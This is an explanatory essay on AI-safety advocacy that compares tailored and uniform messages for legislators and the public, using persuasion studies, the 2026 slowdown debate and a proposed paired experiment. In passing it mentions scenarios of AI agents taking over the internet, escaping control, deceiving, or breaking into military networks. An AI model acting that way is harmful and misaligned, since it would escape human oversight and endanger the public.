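If both audiences count equally, the jobs message is the best single message, with an average effect of 4 points. Using it for the public and the national security message for legislators raises the average to 4.5 points. Tailoring would have added nothing if the jobs message had also worked best with legislators, even if the two audiences differed greatly in other ways.

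MIT News' *Study* describes an experiment by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) that measured this gain among the American public. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or got only basic information about a policy. The policies were universal basic income and an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts which advertisement suits each person. They then showed each of more than 5,000 new participants the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model predicted would suit them best.

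Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. At 70%, if the best advertisement raised support by 3 points, the targeted ones would raise it by about 5. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, so 70% is close to a best case.

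Other experiments have found less benefit from tailoring messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that customizing them had no clear advantage over using one generic message.

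*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favourable to tailoring. It estimates that matching political advertisements to people's personalities would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But the estimate is based on how persuasive participants found the advertisements, not on measured changes in their opinions.

These experiments all tailored messages to different members of the public. Being a legislator is also a single characteristic, so Tappin and colleagues' result gives some reason to think separate messages could help. However, they used data from thousands of people to learn which advertisement suited whom. There aren't enough legislators to repeat that, so an advocate who writes a special version for policymakers today is mostly guessing at what will persuade them.

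### Can anyone pick the right message without testing?

Political professionals are bad at predicting which messages will persuade the public. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues, taken from real sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 23,167 people took part, some of whom read no message.

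The researchers then asked 1,524 professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 laypeople with no such background, to predict how well the messages had worked. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers accounted for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better. Even highly experienced professionals and self-described experts on an issue had no real advantage.

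The experiment collected fewer than 400 responses per message on average, so a comparison of two messages on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 7 points. With that much noise, even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make some mistakes. But the noise made the task harder for laypeople too, so it is a poor explanation for why experience didn't help.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* is more favorable to experts. In that study, 1,034 people forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats separately, which is the kind of forecast advocates need to tailor messages. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results, but every group overestimated the messages' effects.

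Election campaigns increasingly test their messages. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advertisement. An AI safety group could probably afford to test a few public messages on that many people each.

### What elites get wrong about the public

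Policymakers also influence which arguments the public hears, and they can badly misjudge what the public would accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites, who included officials, academics, journalists and people at think tanks, estimated what share of Americans held each of 24 views.

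The elites wrongly thought the public was inward-looking. An average of 80% underestimated public support for policies of international engagement, such as trade, and about 93% overestimated support for withdrawal, such as reducing the commitment to NATO. Their estimates barely correlated with public opinion (0.06). Even elites who favoured engagement assumed that most people favoured it less than they did.

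A paired experiment showed how such an error could affect the choice of message. Elites and citizens read about an imaginary war in Africa and learned that NATO either supported or opposed sending American troops. The public was 19 points more likely to support sending troops when NATO supported it than when NATO opposed it, and Kertzer and colleagues found no significant difference between this effect and the effect on elites. But when elites estimated public opinion, their answers implied that NATO's support would move the public by only 4 points. An adviser who relied on that estimate might drop an argument that is about as persuasive to voters as to elites.

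Something similar could happen with AI. An official who takes loss of control seriously might assume that voters would dismiss it as science fiction, and so talk to them only about jobs. In domestic politics, elites more often make the opposite mistake and assume that the public shares their views. An official who made that mistake and found the risk absurd would expect voters to agree. Both officials would reject a warning about catastrophe without testing it on voters. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials commonly make either mistake about AI.

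Officials who say voters don't care about AI catastrophe may still be partly right. Most Americans accept that the risk exists, but few put AI among their most important issues. So a politician could reasonably decline to campaign on the risk, but would be wrong to expect a speech about it to repel people.

### The argument over a slowdown

Tailoring works best if each audience hears only its own version, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in the essay that called for a slowdown, published on 12 September 2026, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Two days later, President Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

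Amodei had written for policymakers before, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Far more people probably heard about the September essay than read it. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* points out that many people pay little attention to what elites say and are likely to come across it through conversations or friends' posts. They may hear an opponent's summary of a warning before the warning itself.

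In this case, opponents mostly attacked the motives of the people giving the warning. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put fears about AI in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the latest debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks called the reaction "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

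Amodei later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. In September, Trump had asked why business leaders would call for regulation that would bankrupt them. The rules could hardly both bankrupt the companies and benefit them, but a listener who accepts either claim has a reason to distrust the warning.

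The charge of regulatory capture is harder to answer because people who want regulation also make it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise raised the possibility that the companies want to block new competitors. An advocate who tells senators that even the companies want rules, and tells the public that nobody should trust those companies, should expect someone to compare the two statements.

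Trump softened his position, at least in tone. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him saying in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

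### Will opinion on AI split by party?

Trump's posts are elite cues, and similar cues may have helped divide Americans over climate change. A cue can split the parties while barely changing average opinion. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats support compulsory safety tests. If a president's attack lowers Republican support by 10 points and raises Democratic support by 5, average support across two equally large parties falls by only 2.5 points, but the gap between them grows from 5 to 20. A bill that needs votes from both parties would then be much harder to pass.

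The largest recent experiment on political messages about AI found no such split, but it didn't test party cues. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. One promised new jobs, another warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

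| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what safety advocates say, had no significant effect on willingness to sign, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

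The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. For example, the pessimistic one made optimists in particular more likely to mention job losses. The effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the statements reduced polarization, but they measured this by how many people chose an optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one. The fictitious politician also had no party, so Republicans and Democrats had no signal about which side to take. The results suggest that arguments about AI and jobs don't divide people by themselves, but the study didn't test what happens when Trump calls a warning a hoax.

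The effects on policy views had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. But with around 750 people in each group, they could have missed a lasting change of less than about 5 points.

Trump's change of tone on AI offers a better way to test party cues. Researchers could show some Republicans his "hoax" post from September, others his November remark about guardrails, and a third group neither, then ask everyone about compulsory safety tests. Because Trump made both statements, a difference between the first two groups would show how far Republicans follow what he says about AI. Most Trump voters polled that September said the risk was at least moderate, but this doesn't show that they ignore his cues, since cues usually need repetition to work.

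### Does public worry produce the right laws?

Messages to the public can also influence legislators. A campaign about jobs or children might make voters care more about AI, and legislators might then act to win those votes, even if no advocate briefs them.

Legislators respond to what they think the public wants. Kertzer and colleagues cite research arguing that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because officials assumed the public would turn against the mission, even though Americans were more willing to continue than the White House believed. Polls alone may not correct such a mistake, because officials can doubt polls that contradict what they believe about the public.

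People therefore have to show that they are worried, which is a reason for ControlAI to encourage constituents to email their representatives. Most people never take a step like that. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did.

Advocates disagree about whether public pressure over jobs or children would lead to laws against catastrophe. Those in favour of such campaigns can argue that Congress ignores issues nobody votes on, and that a legislator who wins votes with one AI law will be more willing to sponsor another. Opponents can answer that legislators will give the public what it asked for and move on. Much depends on the remedy:

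| Remedy | Helps workers? | Protects children? | Reduces the risk of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for retraining | Yes | No | No |
| Age limits on chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory incident reports | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Independent tests before release | Little | If they cover child safety | If they cover escape and deception |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Perhaps | Little | Yes |

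A campaign about children could plausibly lead to compulsory reports or tests that also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A campaign about jobs seems less likely to do so, because few of the obvious remedies for unemployment make an AI system safer.

The three-country experiment gives the opponents some support. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but didn't clearly lead them to favor a particular policy. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one. A government could satisfy much of this demand with training courses. However, none of the nine policies was a safety test, so the experiment didn't test whether advocates could build support for one by calling for it in a message about jobs. Advocates who begin with jobs or children should at least name a remedy that also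 addresses the danger they care about most.

### When does tailoring become dishonest?

Every speaker chooses what to emphasize. A doctor may tell a runner that smoking damages the lungs and tell a pregnant woman that it harms the baby. Both statements are true, and the doctor would be willing to tell either patient both. An advocate can likewise talk to a defence official about military networks and to a parent about chatbots.

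Advocates mislead at least one audience when they tell policymakers and the public things that can't both be true. For example, an advocate might tell a Senate office that the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, then tell a rally that catastrophe is certain unless the government acts. Another might tell voters that a law will still allow companies to build superintelligence, while telling the law's sponsors that it will stop companies from building it.

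The harder case is an advocate who says only true things about jobs but works on AI because they fear human extinction. Some consider this ordinary politics. People support the same law for different reasons, and a worker who wants protection from layoffs gets it whatever the campaign's founders privately fear. Critics reply that people can't properly judge a campaign if they don't know its purpose. A worker might have refused to help if they had known that the campaign would next demand a halt to AI research, since a halt could deprive them of benefits they wanted.

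A useful test is whether advocates would be comfortable with each audience reading what they told the other. This allows differences in emphasis but not contradictions, and it makes concealing aims risky. The test is also practical, since Sacks and Trump were quick to allege hidden motives in September. A campaign can pass it by stating all its concerns on its website and leading with the one that matters most to each audience.

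Tailoring messages to individuals could also exploit their personal vulnerabilities, such as anxiety. Telling people that they are being targeted may not be enough to prevent this. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to political advertisements matched to people's personalities, and the matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Separate messages for legislators and the public are much less intrusive, because they rely on people's roles rather than on private information about them.

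### Testing one framing on both audiences

An advocacy group could find out whether it needs two messages by running a paired experiment. Suppose it wants to test the claim that an AI system its operators can't control could break into military networks, a framing that seems to suit policymakers better than the public. The plan could work like this:

1. Write one text of about 150 words that makes the claim, describes the attack on Hugging Face and asks for compulsory safety tests. Give both audiences exactly the same text from the same named speaker. The control groups read something equally long about an unrelated subject.
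2. Invite all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators. If 5.4% respond, as in Bram's survey, about 390 will take part. Recruit 4,000 members of the public from the same states.
3. A week beforehand, ask everyone to rate their support for safety tests from 0 to 100, among questions on other subjects. Then randomly assign half of each audience to the message.
4. Ask for the same rating again afterwards, along with how important AI is compared with other issues and whether the country should build more AI weapons. The last question would reveal whether the message has an unwanted effect.
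5. Offer each audience a real action. Citizens could email a representative, and legislators could request a draft bill. These actions aren't equivalent, so compare each only with its own control group.
6. Ask legislators to estimate how the public answered. This would show whether they underestimate its support for safety tests.
7. Repeat the main questions a month later, and publish the plan and the decision rules before collecting any data.

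The early rating in step 3 matters because there are so few legislators. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment without it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in effects of about 9 points, by the same method as the earlier sample-size calculation. If people's earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adding this one question and adjusting for the answer lowers the detectable gap to about 5 points, although many real gaps may be smaller still.

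The table shows three results the group might get on the 0–100 scale, with approximate margins of error, and what it could reasonably do.

| Effect on the public | Effect on legislators | Gap in effects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 ± 1 | +3 ± 4 | −1 ± 4 | Use the same message for both |
| +4 ± 1 | −5 ± 4 | −9 ± 4 | Use it only with the public |
| 0 ± 1 | +8 ± 4 | +8 ± 4 | Use it only with legislators |

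With an effect of 3 ± 4 on legislators, the group couldn't be sure the message had worked on them. It would still have no good reason to write them a separate message, because the effect could be the same as on the public and a serious backfire is unlikely. State legislators who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, and from members of Congress, so the group should treat any decision about Washington as provisional.
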